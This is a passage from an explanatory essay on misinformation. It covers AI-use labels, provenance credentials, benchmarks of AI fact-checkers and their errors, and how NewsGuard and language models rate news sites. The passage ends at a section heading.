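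Compared with unlabeled headlines, the label lowered combined ratings for accuracy and sharing by 0.10 points among readers given no definition and by 0.08 points among those given the strong definition. It had no significant effect among readers given the weak or medium definition. Readers without a definition therefore reacted much as if AI had done everything. When Altay and Gilardi asked such readers what the label meant, the readers agreed most with the statement that AI wrote the whole article.

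More precise labels could therefore protect the pharmacist. A notice that a chatbot drafted her post and that she checked it would probably reduce readers' trust in her only slightly. But the weak and medium definitions described a smaller role for AI and also put a journalist in charge, and the medium one specified where the facts came from. Since the experiment didn't vary these details separately, readers may have responded to the journalist more than to the amount of AI writing.

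The benefit of such a notice also depends on the writer's honesty, since a writer could falsely claim that AI had only corrected the grammar. The notice would then remove readers' suspicion of a false post as easily as of a true one, because it still describes only the post's origin.

More detail doesn't always increase trust. LeeYouk describes a study in which detailed disclosures of AI use, human oversight and accountability in news articles lowered trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred detail. Those readers did check the sources more often, which could help them catch errors. LeeYouk also presents a prototype feed in which creators can disclose their source images, their prompts and which parts of a picture AI generated. In a test with 15 viewers, those who thought well of a creator's disclosure did not consistently trust the content. That may be good, since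 a creator can be open about how they made an image that still gives a false impression.

### Listing the sources

A list of sources gives readers something to check. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon tested the effect of such a list using real AI-generated news articles from HeyWire AI, a Californian company. Americans who saw an AI label found the articles less trustworthy, although they didn't rate them as less accurate or less fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and those who knew more about how journalists work. Most of the loss disappeared when the article also listed the sources the AI had used.

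This result is promising for honest publishers, but it concerns trust, not readers' ability to tell true articles from false ones. Toff and Simon expected the list to reassure readers by acting as a mental shortcut, a sign that the article was in line with other reporting. If it works that way, a list of irrelevant or invented sources might reassure them just as well. To find out, an experiment would have to attach good and bad lists to both true and false articles.

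The list can help a reader check whether a claim is true, which a statement about AI use can't do. If the pharmacist links to the treatment guidelines she used, a patient can open them and see whether they say that antibiotics don't work against the flu. The link would be just as useful if she had written the post herself.

### Showing the full record

Content credentials can show more than whether AI was involved. For *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) had 595 people in the United States and Britain rate posts with images and videos in a simulated Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with it. In the second round, participants could open a panel based on the C2PA standard that showed the edits and who had signed the record.

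The panel helped most with deceptive composites, which are pictures made from several sources. Agreement with the false claims attached to them fell by 0.92 points on a five-point scale for lifestyle posts and by 0.82 for posts about national affairs. Provenance was evidence about truth in these cases, because a picture assembled from several others can't be a photograph of the event it seems to show. But people rated each post twice, so some of the change may have come from seeing it again.

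Notices about faulty records made some authentic images seem less accurate. Feng and colleagues marked some records as "incomplete" or "invalid" in about half of the feeds and compared the ratings with those from people who saw the same posts with normal records. An "incomplete" notice lowered the perceived accuracy of one authentic news image by 0.43 points, and an "invalid" notice lowered that of another by 1.16. An invalid record can be a sign of tampering, but a record may be incomplete for harmless reasons. Participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture, and some asked for green and red icons to show what to trust.

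Feng and colleagues tried 18 versions of the indicator, with different amounts of text and four names for the information. They found that the design had no significant effect on trust, perceived accuracy or how well people said they understood the indicator.

These results are hard to extend to text. An edit history can show that a picture is not what it seems, but for the pharmacist's post it would show only that a chatbot wrote a draft and she changed some words.

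### Two labels on one post

A platform could also say separately whether a post is AI-generated and whether it is true. Altay and Gilardi suggest testing "false" and "AI-generated" labels together to see whether the combination works better or confuses people. Some evidence already exists for misleading images. In Wittenberg and colleagues' second experiment, one label said both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people. It lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, but the researchers found no sign that either message made the other more effective. The "Misleading" label in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment also combined the two messages, and it did no better than the AI label alone.

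Both teams put their combined labels only on misleading images, so the results don't show how a combined label would affect a true post. For the pharmacist, the useful combination would be "AI-generated" and "accurate". "Accurate" might cancel the suspicion that "AI-generated" causes, or readers might notice only "AI-generated". An experiment could test this by putting both kinds of label, separately and together, on true and false posts by people and by AI.

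Pawelczyk and colleagues propose a different addition, a "human-made" label modeled on Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" tags. With it, readers could tell human-made posts from unchecked ones. But the "TRUE" tags worked by showing the result of a fact-check, while the new label would show only a post's origin, so the neighbor's false post about vaccines would qualify for it. If readers rely on labels as they did in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, they might take "human-made" to mean "true" and believe the post more than they would without a label.

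## How is a single claim checked, and how well do machines do it?

To check whether a post is true, professional fact-checkers and AI systems go through roughly the same steps. They pick out the statements worth checking, split them into single claims, restore missing context, look for evidence, judge whether it supports each claim, and give a verdict with sources. Suppose the pharmacist's neighbor writes a second post, again without a chatbot:

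> I'm so sick of flu season. Antibiotics don't work against the flu, and the shot gives you the flu. Most of the people our hospital admitted with it last winter had gotten the shot. One of the nurses there told me privately that she'd never get it.

### From a paragraph to four verdicts

The first sentence expresses a feeling, so there is nothing to check. The others make factual statements. A fact-checker with little time would probably skip the well-known point about antibiotics and focus on any claim that might discourage vaccination. Organizations make these choices very differently. In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) compared two American fact-checking sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, and found that only 6% to 7% of the claims on each had a counterpart on the other.

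Software can be less selective. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a test of chatbots' answers about the news, used a model to list every statement that might be verifiable and then filter the list. Each claim had to make sense on its own, be specific enough to verify, contain a single assertion and keep the meaning of the original. The neighbor's sentence about antibiotics and the shot contains two assertions, one true and one false, so no single verdict would fit it. After splitting it, the checker has four claims in total.

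Someone who sees only one of these claims won't know what "the shot", "our hospital" or "last winter" refers to. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) collects 15,992 claims from Community Notes and requires each to include the names, dates, places and quantities needed to check it without the original post. Rewriting a claim can change its meaning. In the paper's audit, "the highest" had sometimes become "among the highest". If a model rewrote the neighbor's "the shot gives you the flu" as "the flu shot can cause flu-like symptoms", it would replace a false claim with a true one, since the shot can cause a mild fever and aches.

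The evidence for the first two claims is easy to find on health agencies' websites. Checking the claim about admissions requires the hospital's figures. Only the nurse and the neighbor know what she said in private. *CAAFC* (2026), a paper on an automated fact-checker, describes a similar group of claims that public sources can't settle because the evidence is internal to a person or organization. Even when a claim is checkable, there may be no document that contradicts it. Fact-checkers then often trace where the claim came from and show that its supposed basis doesn't support it.

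A good search also looks for what the post leaves out. In *GITSEARCH*, Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) had a model list the gaps in a post, such as a vague reference or missing context, and then search for information to fill them. People preferred the resulting notes to those from an ordinary web search in 59% of comparisons, although both methods used the same model and a single search call.

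The claim about hospital admissions leaves out how many people in the town had gotten the shot. Suppose the hospital admitted 100 people with flu, 60 of them vaccinated, from a town of 50,000 where 80% of residents had gotten the shot. The neighbor's claim is then literally true. But the hospital admitted 60 of 40,000 vaccinated people, or 1.5 per 1,000, and 40 of 10,000 unvaccinated people, or 4 per 1,000. Unvaccinated people were almost three times as likely to be admitted, the opposite of what the post suggests.

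| Claim with its context restored | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics don't work against the flu | Medical guidelines | True |
| The flu shot gives people the flu | Health agencies' explanations that the shot contains no live virus | False |
| Most people whom the county hospital admitted with flu in the winter of 2025–26 had gotten the flu shot | The hospital's figures and the town's vaccination rate | True but misleading |
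| A nurse at the county hospital told the neighbor privately that she would never get the flu shot | None that outsiders can see | Can't be checked |

At professional fact-checking organizations, several people usually decide on the verdict. According to *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), PolitiFact's reporters and editors agree on each rating, and a team of four reviews each statement at FactCheck.org. An AI system may produce a verdict and an explanation in seconds, but the explanation can contain new errors. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard that measures how often models add claims unsupported by the document they were given. The rate was between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models from four leading American companies. Readers therefore need a link to each source and have to check that it supports the verdict.

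### What does a supported-claims score miss?

Researchers often summarize the accuracy of a whole text as the share of its claims that the evidence supports:

score = supported claims / all claims

The neighbor's post scores 2/4, or 50%, because the evidence supports two of its four claims, those about antibiotics and hospital admissions. FActScore introduced this kind of score in 2023 by splitting chatbot-written biographies into short facts and checking them against Wikipedia. A year later, SAFE replaced Wikipedia with Google searches, and VeriScore counted only claims that someone could verify. If the claim about the neighbor's private conversation is left out for that reason, the post scores 2/3, or 67%.

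The score does not distinguish claims that evidence contradicts from claims for which the checker found no evidence. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked each claim. On subjects that Wikipedia covers, 68.4% of the claims by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini were verifiably true, 30.5% were unverifiable, and the evidence refuted only 1.2%.

A misleading text can also get a high score. If the neighbor deleted the claims about the shot causing flu and about the nurse, the post would score 100%, but readers would still conclude that vaccination doesn't help. *Beware of deception* (2023) calls a statement a half-truth if it is partially true but intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. A score based on individual claims can't detect such omissions because it only covers what the text says. *Reasoning About the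 Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission in news, including missing comparisons, consequences and viewpoints. The neighbor's post leaves out the comparison with unvaccinated people.

The score also doesn't reflect framing. If a writer swaps a supported fact in the headline with one in the last paragraph, the score stays the same. Because every claim has equal weight, ten more true sentences about the flu would raise the neighbor's score from 50% to 86%, even though the false claim about the shot would be just as harmful.

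An average over claims can also hide how often readers meet an error. In Wilde and colleagues' test, 4.3% of the claims in an average answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were false. But each answer contained about 17 claims, and 41% of the answers included at least one false claim. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 0.85% of the claims in an average answer were false, and 8.9% of the answers included at least one false claim. An AI judge assessed the claims and tended to reject true ones, so the real error rates may be somewhat lower.

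Finally, a "supported" rating doesn't show how strong the support is, since a blog post and a large clinical trial may both count. Wilde and colleagues therefore rated the quality of cited sources separately. Claude's answers cited better sources than GPT-5.5's (81.5 against 74.3 out of 100) but were much less often free of false claims (59% against 91%).

### How accurate are AI fact-checkers?

Most tests compare an AI system's verdicts with those of people and report a measure called macro F1. For each verdict, such as "false", F1 combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the claims the system called false that really were false, and recall is the share of false claims that it called false. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either proportion is low:

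F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. Unlike accuracy, it penalizes a system that always gives the most common answer. In the test portion of *CommunityFact*, 63% of claims are true, so a system that always answered "true" would be 63% accurate but have a macro F1 of 0.39.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent test of political claims, evaluated 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The main comparison used 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models working from memory had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1. Versions that reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Those that improved gained an average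 of only 0.06, and one model scored 0.03 lower. Web search added 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for its smaller version, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search and almost never cited a page.

When the researchers instead gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a curated database, GPT-4o reached 0.90. They conclude that lacking the right information limits these models more than weak reasoning does. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and when the system retrieved six summaries per claim, the matching one was among them 98% of the time. A model could score very well by finding the right summary and copying its verdict. The experiment shows that models can look up a claim that professionals have already checked, but not that they can check a new one, even with good evidence. The models tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

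Singh and colleagues' *CommunityFact* has results for newer models on a task that is easier because the only possible verdicts are "true" and "false". The table shows macro F1 multiplied by 100 for the three models that could search the web.

| Model | Claim only | With reasoning | With web search | With web search and links from the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 | 77.1 |
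| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 | 77.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 | 85.8 |

Here search made the biggest difference, and even the weakest model with search beat all ten models in the study without it. Reasoning helped two of these three models but slightly hurt Gemini and both versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model. The last column shows the results when the researchers added links that volunteers had cited in the Community Note on the original post. The links improved two models by about two points or less, and the small drop for Gemini could be due to chance. These gains are far smaller than those from PolitiFact's summaries, perhaps because the models could already find much of the evidence and the links did not come with a verdict.

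Models' scores vary widely by subject and language. With web search, GPT-5-nano scored 84 on Japanese claims about finance and 59 on French ones. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a test of 1,913 Japanese claims, models scored lower when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources. A model can also retrieve the right page and fail to use it. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) investigates this problem using facts that changed after the models' training ended.

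Small tests can make fact-checking systems look more accurate than they are. In a comparison reported in *Althea* (2026), ChatGPT with GPT-5 reached the correct verdict on all ten claims, while the AI search engine Perplexity missed two. A system that is right 80% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

### Machines often reject true claims

Overall scores don't show whether a system more often accepts false claims or rejects true ones. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) had GPT-5.4 estimate how misleading 2,159 claims were and compared the estimates with PolitiFact's ratings. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 91% of false and mostly false claims, but also 34% of true and mostly true ones. In signal detection terms, it distinguished true from false claims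 fairly well (d′ of about 1.7) but leaned clearly toward "false" (c of about +0.46).

This tendency to label claims false is a problem where most posts are true. On a feed with 900 true and 100 false posts, a system with these error rates would flag 309 true posts and 91 false ones, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The true claims that PolitiFact selects probably sound more doubtful than ordinary true posts, so the problem would be smaller on a real feed. A platform could raise the threshold for flagging a post, but the system would then miss more false claims.

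The AI judge in Wilde and colleagues' test, which combined GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and could search the web, also rejected too many true claims. Its macro F1 against the experts' verdicts was 0.69. But when senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true, they found that in 60% of cases the judge was right or the claim was open to reasonable dispute. For example, the experts had accepted a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

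### How often do fact-checkers agree with each other?

An accuracy score treats human verdicts as the answer key, so disagreement among people limits how high the score can go. Lee and colleagues found 749 Snopes claims that had a match on PolitiFact, and the two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them, or 70%. They then examined the other 228 by hand:

| Reason for the different ratings | Claims |
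|---|---|
| Snopes has additional ratings, such as "Miscaptioned" | 98 |
| The sites focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| One site checked the claim earlier and found it unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that Snopes and PolitiFact agree closely, though their ratings can differ slightly. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated a similar claim "Mostly False" because the members' office budgets had gone up. The only contradiction was over whether "anyone" in a politician's column on voter fraud meant immigrants or all Americans.

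That conclusion is fair if the question is whether claims are basically right or wrong. But even without the 57 pairs that differed in key details, and so were not really the same claim, only 75% of pairs received identical ratings. An AI system tested on PolitiFact's exact six-point scale would be marked wrong for choosing "False" when PolitiFact chose "Mostly False", the kind of difference that Lee and colleagues set aside. Such near misses may partly explain the low scores in DeVerna and colleagues' test.

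Other comparisons also found that agreement depends on the claim. A study by Chloe Lim included 77 statements that both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker had examined. The two gave the same rating to 49 of them and a close one to 22, according to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*. They agreed less often where politicians had used ambiguous language. An earlier study by Marietta and colleagues found that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

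Professional fact-checkers agree more on the simpler question of whether a post is misleading. When several users had replied to the same post with links to professional fact-checks, an average of 97.9% of the verdicts matched the majority verdict, according to *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023). The figure for Community Notes was 83.1%. However, people usually link to fact-checks of well-known rumors, which tend to be clear-cut.

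In Wilde and colleagues' test, experts who judged claims from chatbots' answers agreed much less. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Most disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard, not about the facts. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and reasonable people can differ over how many states must say so.

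In *CommunityFact*, independent judgments matched the official labels for 90.3% of the audited claims. A system that always agreed with the independent judge would be marked wrong on nearly one in ten of them. Grok's score of 85.8 is a macro F1 and not directly comparable, but it suggests that there is little room left for improvement on this test. The test also has no labels for "misleading but true" or "unverifiable". A model that scored 95 might only have learned the labelers' habits.

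### When the evidence comes later

Thirteen of the differences between Snopes and PolitiFact arose because they checked the claims at different times. On April 9, 2021, for example, Snopes checked a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack and rated it "Unproven". Three days later, PolitiFact rated it "False". Each verdict could have been right given the evidence available when it was made.

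Tests based on old claims don't capture this difficulty, because models can use information that nobody had when the claim first appeared. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026) measured this advantage on a benchmark of real claims with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The model was 78.2% accurate with only evidence that could be dated to before the claim, and 84.4% accurate with all the evidence in the benchmark. The gap was 9.0 points for the 54% of claims without any datable earlier evidence and 3.1 points for the rest. Some earlier pages were excluded because they had no date, so even the 3.1-point gap may overstate the effect of hindsight.

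Models also draw on what they learned in training about how events turned out, which is of little use for checking this morning's news. When Lu and Setiawan gave the model no evidence and replaced names in the claims with placeholders, the share of true claims that it labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. It labelled the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 true with full confidence when the names were included, and false with equal confidence when they were replaced. An older model, trained before almost all of these events, showed no such drop.

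In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to breaking news. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then reviewed. The tested models saw only the evidence available three days before the headline, on the day or three days after it, and could answer "real", "fake" or "ambiguous". The evidence was enough to decide only 694 claims three days before the headline, 2,794 on the day and 2,903 three days after. Most of the remaining claims were deliberately ambiguous.

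Based on the early evidence, "ambiguous" was the right answer for 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer for 81%, including some of those that could already be decided. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B was right for only 24%, because it kept answering "real" or "fake" without enough evidence. Three days after the headline, GPT-5.2 was right for 77%. An AI fact-checker that can't say "nobody knows yet" may therefore mislead people most when a rumor is new and they most want an answer. A verdict of "not enough evidence" also needs a date, so that readers know when to look again.

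### When the evidence is wrong

All of these steps assume that the evidence is more reliable than the claim. A search for the neighbor's claim that the flu shot causes flu may also turn up websites that repeat it. A model that only counts pages could treat ten copies of one source as ten independent sources.

Giving a model correct information doesn't necessarily stop false information from misleading it. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models with downloadable weights on multiple-choice questions, each accompanied by a false statement supporting a wrong answer. The models often chose that answer even when they also saw a correct statement, especially if the false one came first. Telling them to stick to the supplied context reduced these errors, but mainly because they declined to answer, and it lowered their accuracy when the correct statement was present.

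True statements about a different situation also misled the models. For example, a page may correctly say that the nasal-spray flu vaccine contains live, weakened virus, and a model could take this as support for the neighbor's claim about the shot, which contains no live virus. In *MisleadQA*, adding the correct statement almost eliminated this kind of error, so a checker should look for evidence about the exact claim even after finding something that seems to settle it. Removing false pages is harder because the checker would have to know which ones are false. Some systems avoid checking every page by filtering out publishers with poor reliability ratings.

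## What does a source's reliability rating tell you about a claim?

Suppose the pharmacist's neighbor says the flu shot gives people the flu and links to an online article as evidence. A patient could check the claim itself or take a few seconds to look up the website's reliability rating. But the rating covers everything the site publishes, so the patient would have to infer from it how reliable this one article is.

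### How NewsGuard rates a website

NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to rate news sites. It shows readers the scores through a browser extension and licenses them to other companies. NewsGuard says it covers more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement. In the method described in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, an analyst judges each site on nine criteria:

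| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Doesn't publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge and discloses conflicts of interest | 5 |
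| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

A site gets either all of a criterion's points or none. NewsGuard acknowledges that this can make scores less precise, but considers partial points unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites. The analyst explains the score in a "Nutrition Label" and asks the publisher for comment if the site seems to fail a criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review each label before it is published. NewsGuard treats sites that score 60 or more as generally credible, though it warns of "significant exceptions" for those scoring below 75. It calls sites below 60 unreliable.

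A score of 80 means that a site met criteria worth 80 points, not that 80% of its articles are true. A hypothetical site could fail the two criteria worth the most points, on false content and responsible reporting, but pass the other seven. It would score 60 and count as credible with exceptions. A second hypothetical site could report accurately but not name its owners, editors or writers, label its advertising, publish corrections or separate news from opinion. It would score 50 and count as unreliable, although a reader who cares only about truth should prefer it to the first. Such cases are probably rare, since a site that publishes serious falsehoods will often fail on corrections or headlines too.

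A site can publish some false claims and still get full marks from NewsGuard. It passes the first criterion as long as NewsGuard judges that the claims don't put visitors at significant risk of being misled.

NewsGuard's criteria also cover AI-generated text, mainly how sites oversee it. A site can lose the 18 points for responsible reporting if it publishes AI content without disclosure or adequate oversight and this leads to egregious errors. It can also lose the five points for naming its writers if it regularly uses AI without saying so, even when the content is accurate.

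### How closely do raters agree?

Several organizations, including NewsGuard, rate news sites using different criteria. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings covering 11,520 web domains. The table shows some of these ratings, converted to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). NewsGuard allowed the researchers to publish only five of its scores.

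| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | Not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Before It's News | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

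The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others. They agree less on some individual sites, such as Common Dreams, a progressive news site that scored 0.75 with one rater and 0.03 with another.

Before combining the ratings, Lin and colleagues had to estimate many missing ones from those that existed, because the professional fact-checkers had rated only 60 domains and NewsGuard 8,178. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation among domains. This combination accounted for 68% of the variation. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives Reuters a score of 1.00 and Natural News, a site known for false health claims, 0.00. The published composite leaves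 out NewsGuard's ratings because of the company's terms, but including them made little difference.

Raters who agree on how sites rank may still disagree on which are unreliable. If NewsGuard's threshold of 0.60 were applied to the other sets, 80% of the domains rated by the professional fact-checkers would fall below it, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes Media, partly because the fact-checkers mostly rated poor sites. Estimates of how much misinformation people read will therefore depend on whose ratings a study uses.

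Agreement also doesn't prove the ratings are right. Lin and colleagues note that a bias shared by all the raters would carry over into the composite. They compared opinions about publishers and did not check samples of articles, so their data don't show how often a site with a score of 0.86 publishes something false.

### From the publisher to the article

The patient would need that error rate to turn a rating into a probability. As an invented example, suppose fact-checkers examined random samples of health articles and found that the main claim was false in 2% of those on a highly rated site and 30% of those on a poorly rated one. If the patient knew nothing else about an article, she could use its site's figure as the chance that its main claim is false. If she believed every main claim on the first site and none on the second, she would accept two false claims and reject 70 true ones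 for every 100 articles she read on each.

Even on the poorly rated site, an article would be more likely true than false, so a poor rating is a better reason to check a claim than to reject it. Once the patient has found good evidence about flu shots, the site's rating adds little.

A publisher's rating can be a poor guide to a particular article, because good outlets make mistakes and a single score covers many writers and subjects. An outlet could be excellent on local politics and weak on medicine. Microsoft, whose browser can display the ratings, tells users on a support page that NewsGuard rates whole sites, not specific articles. It gives the example of the Seattle Times, which has a perfect score but also publishes opinion pieces.

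Unreliable sites publish plenty of true stories. Lin and colleagues point out that these sites often reproduce reports from better sources, such as the Associated Press. The same report could therefore appear next to a good rating on one site and a bad one on another.

New websites have no record to rate. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) warn in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* that language models have made it easy to fill new sites with articles faster than people can assess them. A missing rating may mean only that no analyst has looked at the site yet.

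Many posts don't name a publisher. The neighbor's first post about vaccines and infertility had no link, so there was no site to look up. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms that mainly host unvetted posts by users. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, a study of seven social media platforms, had the same limit. It used the composite ratings, so it could include only posts that linked to a rated domain.

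A chatbot's answer may cite several publishers or none. If it cites a highly rated one, the rating applies to the cited page, which the chatbot may have misreported. In Wilde and colleagues' test of answers about the news, Claude cited better sources than GPT-5.5 but made false claims more often.

### Do ratings change what people read and believe?

In the summer of 2020, Aslett, Guess and colleagues tested NewsGuard's extension on people's own computers (*News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, 2022). They surveyed American adults and offered a randomly chosen group an incentive to install it. In search results and social media feeds, the extension put a green shield next to links to sites scoring 60 or more and a red one next to links to sites scoring less. Three to four weeks later, 3,337 people completed a second survey. The researchers also had records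 of the websites that 968 participants visited.

The extension had no detectable average effect on the quality of the news people read. The group with the extension did not visit fewer unreliable sites or more reliable ones. Participants also judged ten widely circulated statements about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six false and four true. The extension had no detectable effect on belief in the false statements or the true ones. Trust in the media did not change either.

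The experiment was large enough to detect fairly small effects, about 0.065 standard deviations for attitudes and 0.09 for browsing. These figures are averages over everyone offered the extension, including people who did not install it. The paper is unclear about how many did. It reports that 95% of the group passed a first check that the extension was running, but elsewhere it puts installation at 57% among those who completed the second survey. If the lower figure is right, the effect on people who installed the extension could have been almost twice as large as the average without being detected, though it would still have been small.

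Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% of those with browsing records had not visited any unreliable news sites in the weeks before the experiment, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6. Many also saw few ratings, since half of them spent no more than a few seconds a day on Google's results pages. A shield next to a link also can't help someone judge a false claim they hear from a friend.

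Among the tenth of participants who had read the least reliable news, the average score of the news they read did rise, by 5.4% while the extension was working and by 8.6% in the two weeks after its free version stopped showing ratings. For someone whose news had averaged 70 points, these would be gains of about four and six points. Aslett and colleagues suggest that people gradually learned which sites were unreliable.

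This result is only suggestive. It rests on about 97 people, a tenth of the 968, divided between two groups, and the researchers had not planned this analysis. They looked at several groups and measures, which raises the odds that one of them would show an effect by chance. They also found no significant improvement among older people, Republicans or people with weaker digital skills, whom they had expected to read more unreliable news. A new experiment could settle the question by recruiting many more regular readers of unreliable sites.

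The experiment tested whether ratings change behavior, not whether they are accurate. A rating could be a good guide to a site's articles and still have no effect because people ignore it or rarely visit the sites it warns about. Aslett and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants saw a rating next to a mock article, and the rating did affect how true they found the article's claim.

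NewsGuard has since replaced the red and green icons with the score itself (NewsGuard, *Note to Users*). The old icons didn't show how close a site was to the threshold. Aslett and colleagues list Fox News among the sites with a green shield, but it scored 57, below the threshold for green, in the ratings that Lin and colleagues obtained in September 2022. With the old icons, an unchanged Fox News article from 2020 would have gone from green to red.

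### Can a language model rate publishers?

Ratings by journalists are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models, from Google, OpenAI and Meta, the text of 2,302 news sites' homepages and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They agreed less often on the sites it rated reliable, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classified a third of those as unreliable. Loru and colleagues point out that a homepage may not show whether a publisher corrects its errors or discloses its owners.

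All three models also wrongly called reliable right-leaning sites unreliable much more often than reliable centrist or left-leaning ones. The comparison used equal numbers of sites from each group, so the imbalance doesn't come from having more sites of one kind. When the models listed the homepage words that had influenced their judgment, "Trump", "Biden" and "deep state" were among the most common for unreliable sites.

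This comparison treated NewsGuard's ratings as correct, so it can't show whether the models were too harsh on right-leaning sites or NewsGuard was too lenient. But replacing NewsGuard with one of these models would not satisfy people who think NewsGuard's ratings are unfair to conservatives, because the models were even harsher on right-leaning outlets.

A model with no information about a site may base its rating on the site's name. Eldifrawi and colleagues give several examples from Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. Media Bias/Fact Check, the rating site they used as their standard, gives migrationcenter.co.uk low credibility. Llama rated it "medium" because, judging by the name, it "appears to be a website related to immigration and visa services". The researchers say that assumption was wrong. Gemma also described the site as an immigration service and commented on its design and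 navigation.

For gooddaytemple.com, another low-credibility site, Gemma invented a California charity with a four-star rating from a charity evaluator. Llama correctly rated the site "low", but only because it found no information about it. A reader who saw only the rating would not know it had no evidence behind it.

These are selected examples from two older models, so they don't show how often models guess. Eldifrawi and colleagues also tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on a balanced set of 300 sites with low, medium or high credibility. Given a site's name and up to five of its articles, GPT-5.5 matched Media Bias/Fact Check's rating 59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

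The researchers' own system never sees the site's name. Llama 3.3 compares each article with Google search results and looks for propaganda, political bias and misleading headlines. Newer articles then get more weight:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

Articles from the same year as the newest article have a weight of 1, those from the year before have 1/2, and those from two years before have 1/3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the weighted results, produces the final rating. The system was 88% accurate overall. On 60 sites whose articles had appeared after Llama's release, half of them entirely new, it was 92% accurate, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5.

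Part of this advantage comes from training, because the decision tree had learned from Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites and GPT-5.5 had not. Still, the results suggest that automated ratings of new sites can work if they use enough articles. With too few, the system made the opposite mistake to the patient's and judged a whole publisher by one article. It rated Fox News highly credible because the only Fox article in the data set was accurate and neutral, while Media Bias/Fact Check gives the outlet low credibility. Every misjudged site the researchers analyzed had fewer than eight articles in the data set.

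This method also loses much of the convenience of a source rating, because it requires checking many articles before scoring the publisher. Looking at which sites people share together takes less work. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, used links from 24,658 Telegram chats to predict the composite ratings. Unreliable sites tended to appear in the same chats as other unreliable sites. But the best model put only 63% of sites into the correct category out of three, and it recognized 101 of the 171 unreliable sites.

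### Who may rate the news?

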